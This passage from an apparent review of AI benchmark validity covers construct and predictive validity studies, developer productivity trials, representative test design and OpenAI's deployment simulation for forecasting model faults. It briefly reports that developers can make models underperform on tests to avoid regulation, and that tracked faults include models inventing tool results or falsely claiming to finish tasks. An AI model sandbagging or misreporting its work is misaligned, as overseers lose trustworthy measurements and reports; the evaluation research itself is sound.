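- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.
- 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.
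- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% figure overstates how many benchmarks are known to be valid, because reviewers counted modest evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured users' intentions. The low use of statistics is easier to interpret. With a margin of error like the 3.5 points in the earlier 500-item test, a two-point lead may be luck.

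Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of questions can limit the conclusions a score supports. AIME, a mathematics competition that many benchmark makers draw on, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, and a score on AIME questions would not show that.

They judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning. The questions and scores are the same under both interpretations, so the example illustrates Kane's point.

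The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Benchmarks that share a name

A paper can contain a justification and still be wrong about what its benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by comparing results across benchmarks, using two ideas adapted from psychology. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, two arithmetic exams should rank pupils similarly, and their rankings should differ more from a spelling exam's ranking.

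Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen concerned capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 concerned safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then correlated the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48.

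The capability benchmarks showed convergent validity but mostly lacked discriminant validity. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with scores on other reasoning benchmarks, and only summarization was clearly distinct. This fits the single strong factor that Zhu found in a different set of benchmarks.

To check this result on individual questions, the researchers used a standard formula from educational testing. Like the formula Recht and colleagues used for images, it bases the chance of a correct answer on the model's skill minus the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first with one skill estimate per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate estimate for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate estimates should predict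 better. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate estimates improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction).

The same method did detect an expected difference between benchmarks that measure refusal of harmful requests and those that measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless ones. Cautious models tend to do well on the first kind and badly on the second. For these pairs, treating the skills as separate improved the predictions by 0.062.

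Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between them were close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may still be good, since a property such as bias may have several parts that do not rise and fall together. But a developer cannot treat one bias score as a measure of bias in general.

BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, is a clear example. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have failed to work out that the information is missing.

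Desai and colleagues calculated how strongly the BBQ accuracy ranking correlates with reasoning benchmarks, on average, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks:

$$D = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}}$$

The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so the ranking follows reasoning more closely than bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so a company could improve its model's reasoning, see the BBQ score rise, and announce that the model is less biased, even though its stereotypes were unchanged elsewhere. The score still supports a narrower claim about how often the model answers questions of this kind correctly.

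How benchmarks are scored also affects how well they agree. A shared score format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared named property did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The results of two tests may therefore seem to confirm each other because both are graded the same way.

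Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. This is an important gap because reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct skills that improve together.

### Predicting eight further tasks

A more demanding check compares scores with an outside standard, or criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the predictive form of this check, which tests whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) used a set of other test tasks as the criterion in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*.

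They studied four well-known benchmarks of commonsense, the everyday background knowledge that people rarely state. In HellaSwag, for example, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an ordinary situation. The eight further tasks, which should need similar knowledge, included False Beliefs, in which a model must keep track of what a character wrongly believes; TRIP, which involves following physical changes through a story; and tests of sarcasm and indirect requests.

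Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 models from six families, all with publicly available weights. A buyer would learn nothing new from a commonsense benchmark if its scores reflected only a model's size and general ability. To check for this, they included three control benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science, and tested for incremental validity, which is whether the commonsense scores improve a forecast that already uses model size and the control scores. They fitted the forecast on five families and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each family.

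Adding commonsense scores greatly improved the forecasts for two tasks. For False Beliefs, it raised $R^2$ from about −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average, to 0.48. For TRIP, it raised $R^2$ from 0.04 to 0.45. These are the best results from several combinations of benchmarks, so they somewhat overstate the gains. For sarcasm and for CEI, another social and emotional task, every forecast that used commonsense scores was worse than guessing the average.

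A second analysis removed the effects of size, family and control scores from the correlations, and no significant relationship remained. With only 23 models, a real relationship could easily go undetected, so it is still unclear how much commonsense scores add to general ability.

The results are discouraging for anyone choosing a model. Models moved six places on average between a commonsense ranking and a ranking on one of the further tasks, while two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places on average.

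The researchers also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, whose makers had removed or rewritten faulty questions. Three of these ranked the models much as the originals did and were not reliably better at predicting results on the further tasks. The fourth, a paraphrase of the WinoGrande benchmark, changed the ranking but predicted at least one task less well. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Fixing faulty questions is worthwhile, but the makers of a repaired benchmark still need to show that its scores are better at predicting anything else.

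All eight criterion tasks are themselves multiple-choice tests, and some are small. CEI has just 31 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, and noise may explain part of the failure there. Gevers and Daelemans show that scores on one test can fail to predict scores on another, but they do not measure how well any of the benchmarks predict performance in deployment, which they leave to future research.

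### Researchers, buyers and regulators

The amount of evidence needed depends on who uses the score. A researcher comparing two training methods needs the least. If both methods use the same training data, the researcher needs enough new test items to rule out chance and a second benchmark to check that the ranking holds.

Buyers first need to know whether the benchmark covers their own work, a property psychologists call content validity. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for this, which takes a user's description of a task and finds relevant questions in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When the description changed from programming in Python to programming in another language, Go, the tool found far fewer relevant questions. A company that writes its software in Go may therefore be relying on a score that mostly reflects Python. The format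 of the questions also matters, since some of the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came close to last when they had to complete passages on the same subject.

Buyers also have to weigh benefits against drawbacks, the first of the conditions for a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that each repair a company accepts saves its programmers 20 minutes, and each one it rejects wastes 30. The system saves time overall only if the company accepts more than 60% of its repairs. At the advertised 80%, the company would save an average of 10 minutes per request. At the 53% acceptance rate in the earlier example, it would lose about 3.5 minutes per request, even though the same benchmark result could be correct in both cases.

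Regulators have the heaviest burden, because their decisions bind people who did not choose the test. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, review criticism of benchmarks for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, although their views are not the Commission's official position. They list several roles for benchmarks in the EU AI Act:

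- Article 15(2) gives them a part in measuring the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.
- Under Article 51(1) and Annex XIII, they help to determine whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk.
- Articles 66(g) and 68(3) give the Act's Board and its Scientific Panel a role in developing them.

This list describes the Act before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended it.

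The first two roles require different arguments. A claim about the accuracy of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, concerns the system in its intended setting, so the test has to resemble that setting, including the kinds of people the system will affect. A claim about high-impact capabilities concerns what a model can do at all. A test that imitated ordinary use might miss an ability that few customers ever use, so evaluators have reason to make conditions more favourable to the model than in normal use.

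A company's incentives also depend on how a score will be used. It wants a high accuracy score, but it may prefer a low score on a test that could place its model in a more heavily regulated class. Eriksson and colleagues note research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests. A regulator would need evidence that the accuracy score isn't inflated and that the score used for classification isn't deflated.

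Fairness and wider effects, the other two conditions for a decision, also matter more in regulation. A hiring system that is accurate on average may be inaccurate for one group of applicants. Because developers optimise for the standard a regulator sets, an argument that was sound when the regulator adopted the benchmark may need new evidence a year later.

### Cost and confinement to the laboratory

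One objection is that hardly anyone will do all this work. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that their framework is demanding for researchers, and that people who use a benchmark often had no part in building it, so they cannot control many of the conditions. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, and a small company choosing an assistant for its help desk will not do anything similar.

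People can share much of the work, however. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and compare the results at fairly low cost. A search with BenchBrowser takes about five seconds. People can also save effort by checking the weakest assumption first or by claiming less. For example, a company that uses Go can stop reading a benchmark report as soon as it learns that nearly all the questions are in Python.

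A harder objection is that the argument can rest entirely on laboratory evidence. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks with each other, and Gevers and Daelemans compared them with other tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that anyone who evaluates AI should put predictive validity first, and warns that evaluation may be limited to artificial laboratory conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) shows how this can happen even in a careful review. It used a validity framework closely related to Freiesleben and Zezulka's, but left out criterion validity because no established standard exists for the properties it studied.

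Defenders can reply that an argument about deployment fails by their own rules if it rests only on laboratory results. Such an argument depends on the condition that test results carry over to use, and the third step requires evidence for that condition. A developer without this evidence has to narrow the claim from "repairs 80% of customers' faults" to "repaired 80% of the faults in our test".

This is a good answer to the charge that validity theorists ignore deployment. It is less helpful to buyers, who have to decide about the product and have little use for a limited statement about the test. Validity theory also has no general threshold for how much evidence is enough, so a long report on well-supported conditions could make a product look safer than it is while the condition about deployment remains untested. Testing that condition requires records of how the system performs for its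 users.

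## The view that systems must be studied where they are used

When a bank starts using a coding assistant, the results depend on the bank's staff and procedures as well as the model. Programmers choose which jobs to give it and how to describe them, colleagues review what it produces, and managers decide what to release. Some researchers count these people and procedures as part of the deployed system. If they are right, even a well-designed test of the model alone leaves out much of what it is supposed to represent.

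### People as part of the system

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* compares benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities, such as language understanding, to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms for carrots and for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads back outside. Someone has to choose what goes into a data set, and often chooses what is convenient. The makers of GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, started from 30 proposals by colleagues and dropped some because of licensing problems or awkward formats. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the US and only about 1% each from China and India.

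On this argument, a general benchmark remains incomplete however many tasks are added to it. The argument does not apply to every benchmark, and the paper recommends using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. A bank could address most of the objection by testing an assistant on faults from its own software.

The argument in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies even to the bank's test. A model may write code that works but that users often misunderstand and apply wrongly. That code would pass a test that only runs it. Evaluators can check from a model's output whether a statement is false, but they need to study people to find out whether anyone believes it, and the wider system to find out how it spreads. According to a review the paper cites, by the end of 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account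 of how people interact with it.

Users can even change which system is better. Suppose a system working alone is right with probability $a$, and its users notice and correct a share $c$ of its errors. If they never spoil a correct answer, the share of final answers that are correct is

$$q = a + (1-a)\,c$$

In an invented example, one system is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes look plausible and users catch only a fifth of them, so 92% of final answers are correct. Another is right only 85% of the time, but users catch four-fifths of its mistakes, so 97% of final answers are correct. A benchmark run on the two models alone would rank them in the wrong order. If users caught the same share of every system's mistakes, the better model would stay ahead. The possibility of a reversal is a more serious challenge to benchmarks than a general drop in scores, because it also threatens the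 defence that benchmarks rank systems correctly.

Benchmarks in the natural sciences may leave out laboratory work. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, discuss the search for solid materials that conduct ions in batteries. A model can score well at predicting conductivity without being able to take a candidate material through synthesis, which may take months, and revise its ideas when measurements don't match them. Their position paper explains how a benchmark could mislead but does not measure how often this happens.

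### Code that maintainers would accept

Software offers better evidence because automated tests and people can judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects. It counts an issue as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the same code.

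Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each submission. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

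Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. In the earlier coding example, the invented reviewers rejected only a quarter. Some rejected changes did not fix the fault or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The test scores also did not reflect some progress, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

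METR's result counts against taking benchmark scores literally, as if a model that solves 60% of the benchmark could resolve 60% of real issues. METR does not object to using benchmarks to compare models, nor does it conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments and revise, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

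Expert judgement matters even more when the task has no agreed test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

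The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own automated reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A benchmark of research engineering would have recorded that the experiments worked, but not that they failed to answer the question.

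Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

Neither study observed a system in everyday use. Both added an expert's standard to a test, which suggests that evaluators can recover part of what a benchmark leaves out if they pay for better grading. Evaluators can detect other omissions automatically. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) suggest that systems look better on benchmarks than in deployment partly because average scores hide how much results vary and how large the errors are. They had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write the same data-analysis program 20 times. Three programs did not run, eight did about as well as middling human entries in a 2016 statistics competition,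 and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Anyone could add repeated runs like these to an ordinary benchmark.

### A trial with experienced developers

Evaluators cannot add users so easily, because what matters is how people work when they have the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The trial had the following steps:

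1. Developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The equivalent of a coin flip decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. They did the work, revised it after the usual review, and reported how long it took.

Developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the results by leading them to split one job into several. The outcome was the relative change in average time:

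$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. (The raw difference was 34%, but the analysis corrected for the AI tasks being slightly harder.) The developers had predicted that AI would shorten tasks by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a reader of that benchmark would hardly have expected them to slow anyone down.

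The benchmark leaves out the time a skilled person spends working with the model. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that the model helped little when they already knew what to do. Becker and colleagues warn that this evidence about causes is only suggestive, and that AI might well speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects.

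In an earlier trial, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. They estimated that engineers with AI finished it about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Together, the trials show that AI tools can speed up work in one setting and slow it down in another. They don't show that assigning the tasks makes AI look more helpful, because the trials differed in their tools, developers and projects as well as in who chose the tasks.

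METR (2025) considered it a much more robust lesson that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down. The caution was sensible. METR (2026) later reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
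| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR regards the new figures as unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. Suppose, for illustration, that AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, all equally long. The true average saving is 25%, but if developers keep the last three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off.

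### A company that doubled its output

Measuring an individual developer's time still leaves out what happens to the work afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should, within a year, double the number of pull requests merged into the main code per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

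The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the part of the increase connected with AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that output rose by 46%. This estimate is uncertain, because two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

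The study also found that the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

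A benchmark run on the model would not have measured the burden on reviewers, and neither did the company's own target, which counted only merged pull requests. Studying a system in the field therefore doesn't guarantee that people measure the right thing. A pull request is a proxy for useful work, much as a benchmark item is, and staff have a reason to produce more pull requests once a manager sets a target. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the added requests were larger than before and included more new features and repairs, but they could not measure what the added code was worth.

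### Answers that arrive late

The main practical objection is that nobody can study how people use a product until people have it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence before the release, and the best field evidence is usually about earlier models. Programmers in the METR trial used tools from the first half of 2025. Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to repeat their work with newer models when they published their results.

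Cost is less of an obstacle than delay. The METR trial involved about 490 hours of work, which comes to roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the researchers' own time. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large suite of language benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialised processors.

Field results can also be hard to attribute to a particular model. Three major models came out during the period that He and colleagues studied, but the company's records did not show who used which. When the researchers tested for an effect of each release, they also tested a month with no release and found an effect just as large. Their data support a conclusion about adopting AI tools and continuing to use them, but would not help a buyer choose between two models.

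Advocates of field evaluation can reply that other industries start studying a product in use before its full release. Drug companies test a treatment on a few people before many, and regulators collect reports of harm once it is on sale. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 vaccines. After reports to a US database revealed cases of heart inflammation, health authorities adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, who were most affected. AI has fewer institutions of this kind, and Weidinger and colleagues describe government efforts such as NIST's pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) as being at an early stage.

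An AI developer can copy the staged approach by releasing a model to a small share of users first. If a failure does not occur in $n$ independent uses, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The hospital in the earlier example, which could tolerate one dangerous answer in 10,000, would need about 30,000 uses without a dangerous answer to have that confidence in the model. It would also need a reliable way to recognise dangerous answers, and early users who resemble the rest.

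Staged release works best for failures that appear quickly. At He's company, the gain in output was about 1.5-fold after three months of use and twofold after nine, and human review declined over a similar period. A two-week pilot would have missed most of both changes. Staged release also offers no protection once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot take it back.

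Field studies can still help with a release decision if developers use them to improve their tests instead of waiting for field results on each model. If users of an earlier model often misread its code, as in Weidinger and colleagues' example, the developer can add a test of how readable the next model's code is. This position is more modest than the claim that no suite can represent a deployed system, since it treats the suite as a surrogate that people must keep checking against use.

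### Comparing the same models in several workplaces

Much of the disagreement with those who defend benchmarks as rankings is about a quantity that researchers could measure. Suppose several organisations each try several models on their own work, and $y_{mo}$ is the average benefit from model $m$ in organisation $o$, for example the minutes saved per accepted change after subtracting reviewers' time. It can be split into parts:

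$$y_{mo} = \mu + a_m + b_o + c_{mo}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better or worse the model is than average, and $b_o$ is how much more or less the organisation benefits from AI in general. The last term, $c_{mo}$, is how well this model suits this organisation in particular.

If model A saves 20 minutes per task at one company and 10 at another, while model B saves 15 and 5, A is five minutes better at both. Users and workflows affect how much time each model saves, but a benchmark could still rank the models correctly. If B instead saves 15 minutes at the second company, B is better there, and no single ranking is right for both companies.

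To measure these terms, several organisations would each have to run the randomised comparison described earlier for a single company, and also give some tasks to people working without AI. They would need enough tasks per model to distinguish a real $c_{mo}$ from chance, and benchmark scores for the same model versions. Buyers could choose by benchmark if the scores followed $a_m$ and the $c_{mo}$ terms were small compared with the gaps between models. They would then need a local trial only to find out how much they would gain. If the $c_{mo}$ terms were as large as those gaps, buyers would have to try the models on their own work before choosing.

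METR's study of maintainers comes closest to this design, because it compared test results with maintainers' judgments of the same code from five models. But nobody was using the models to do a job, and the study covered only one benchmark. A full comparison would take months, and newer models would probably have replaced the tested ones by the end. The relative size of the terms could still help buyers judge how far to trust the next set of scores, provided that people used the new models in much the same way.

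## The view that tests should be sampled from real use

Field studies usually produce results after a company has released its system. Some evaluators try to get part of the same information earlier by testing a new system on a sample of the questions people asked its predecessor. This is still a test, because no user sees the new system's answers, but the questions come from users rather than test designers. Psychologists and software engineers each developed a version of this idea long before language models existed.

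### Sampling situations as well as people

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) criticizes his fellow psychologists for choosing the people they studied carefully but taking very little care over what they showed them. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from a face, 63 judges looked at photographs of just 12 children. Another psychologist cited a newspaper story about a crowd that could not tell which of two people on a stage was a railway president and which was a criminal. A bigger crowd would not have made that result more general, because the result would still have been about only two faces.

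Brunswik's alternative is representative design, in which the experimenter randomly samples the situations that people encounter in their normal surroundings. He suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, since people are probably more alike than situations are.

Brunswik tried it on the perception of size. An object casts a smaller image on the eye when it is far away, yet people can usually judge how big it really is. An experimenter interrupted one student during her ordinary days, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. This gave 174 situations, and he analysed the 93 in which the length she judged lay at right angles to her line of sight. Her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The result covers only one person but a great variety of objects, whereas a laboratory study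 of 100 students judging the same three rods would cover many people but few objects.

Brunswik adds that random situations reveal both successes and occasional major failures in their natural proportions (reproduced in Brunswik Society, 2022).

*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reports mixed evidence on whether the choice of situations affects results, from nine studies that compared people's judgments of realistic and unrealistic cases. Its best evidence of an effect comes from research on overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right only about 80% of the time.

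Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that people looked overconfident partly because of how the questions were chosen. Suppose someone is asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger, and knows only that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and Baltimore does not. Among the 50 largest US cities, when only one city in a pair has such an airport, that city is the larger one 60% of the time, so a person who relies on this clue should be 60% confident. The clue gave the wrong answer for Atlanta and Baltimore. An experimenter who chooses many pairs for which the clue fails will make sensible people look overconfident. With randomly drawn pairs of German cities, participants were right 71.7% of the time and their average confidence was 70.8%. With a selected set of questions, they were right 52.9% of the time and their average confidence was 66.7%. A later review of 130 data sets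 found that overconfidence was close to zero, on average, when the questions were representative.

Benchmark designers who keep only the questions that current models get wrong select in much the same way. Their tests are good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on such questions is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

Representative design has two long-standing problems. Researchers must decide which population of situations to sample, and Brunswik admitted that he had not defined his precisely. The method is also laborious. Dhami and colleagues examined 98 studies that tested people's judgment on invented cases, and only ten combined the features of a case as they occur together in reality. Brunswik's followers did so in three of 42 studies, no more often than other researchers.

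### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers arrived at the same principle because they wanted to predict how often a program would fail. John Musa defined a program's operational profile as a list of all its operations with the probability of each. In an example from Musa (1999), 15% of a telephone system's calls are fax calls, so fax calls should make up 15% of the test cases.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this tradition to language models. In the simplest case, the probability that a system fails on the next request is

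$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} P_{op}(x)\,O(x)$$

Here $P_{op}(x)$ is the probability that a user makes request $x$, and $O(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. Users who make different requests can therefore see different failure rates from the same system, as in the earlier example of easy and hard requests. Zhao concludes that reliability is a property of a system as used by a particular kind of user.

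Zhao also distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, people look for faults to remove, so they favour hard and suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and estimate how often it will fail. The number of faults found in debug testing is a poor guide to that failure rate. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults each showed up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao places most hard benchmarks closer to debug testing.

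The weakness of an operational profile is that engineers need it before release but can observe it only afterwards. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) says the exact profile is difficult, if not impossible, to know beforehand, and recommends test plans that work tolerably under several profiles. When engineers gave a large industrial system to its first outside users, its reliability differed from what they had expected. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributes the gap to a difference in profiles.

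Companies that run chatbots are better placed, because their logs record what people asked the previous model. But a random sample of logs can be repetitive. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, built a test for the technology company T-Tech from about 100,000 requests a month. Most came from software that fills in a few fixed templates, so a random sample contained many near-copies. Methods that chose the most varied requests produced samples that differed greatly from actual use. The researchers instead grouped requests by template and sampled each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests then gets ten times as many places in the test as one with 100, although it accounts for a hundred times as much use. This makes the test more varied, but T-Tech would have to reweight the results to match actual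 use before treating them as a success rate.

### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

The most detailed trial of the idea so far comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. From each they keep everything up to one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
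2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list of known faults and fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that checks replies for each fault. The share of simulated replies with a given fault is the forecast.
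5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

If $X$ is the candidate and $Y$ the model whose users supplied the conversations, the forecast for fault $c$ is $r_c(X \to Y)$, which should predict the rate $r_c(X)$. In the vocabulary of ship models, the developer assumes that the key is to copy the number unchanged, and checks this assumption after every release. The logs also offer a partial way out of the extrapolator's circle, because the developer already knows what people ask, though not how the new model will answer.

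The simulation covers only one reply, whereas real users would react to what the new model says, and the conversation might take a different course. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

They applied the method to the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 faults, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but finalized those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

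### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, across nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model. Among the faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 92% of cases and the Challenging Prompts in 54%.

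Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the six cases that the Challenging Prompts got wrong concern extremist content. No model had given a bad answer to any of the prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change. The other two cases in which only the simulation was right both concern help with violent wrongdoing. The simulation's advantage is real but rests on these two kinds of content. Across all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly moved, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

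Forecasts of the rates themselves are less impressive than their correlation with the actual rates suggests. Some faults are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. Across 60 combinations of fault and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. By the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Predicting that every fault would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2 would have achieved about 0.87.

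The forecast of no change is therefore the opponent to beat, and Williams and colleagues had registered that comparison publicly as their main hypothesis. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a fault occurs $K$ times in $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$L(p) = -\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

and a lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 faults but did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the main hypothesis found no support. The following rates, per 100,000 replies, include its best and worst forecasts:

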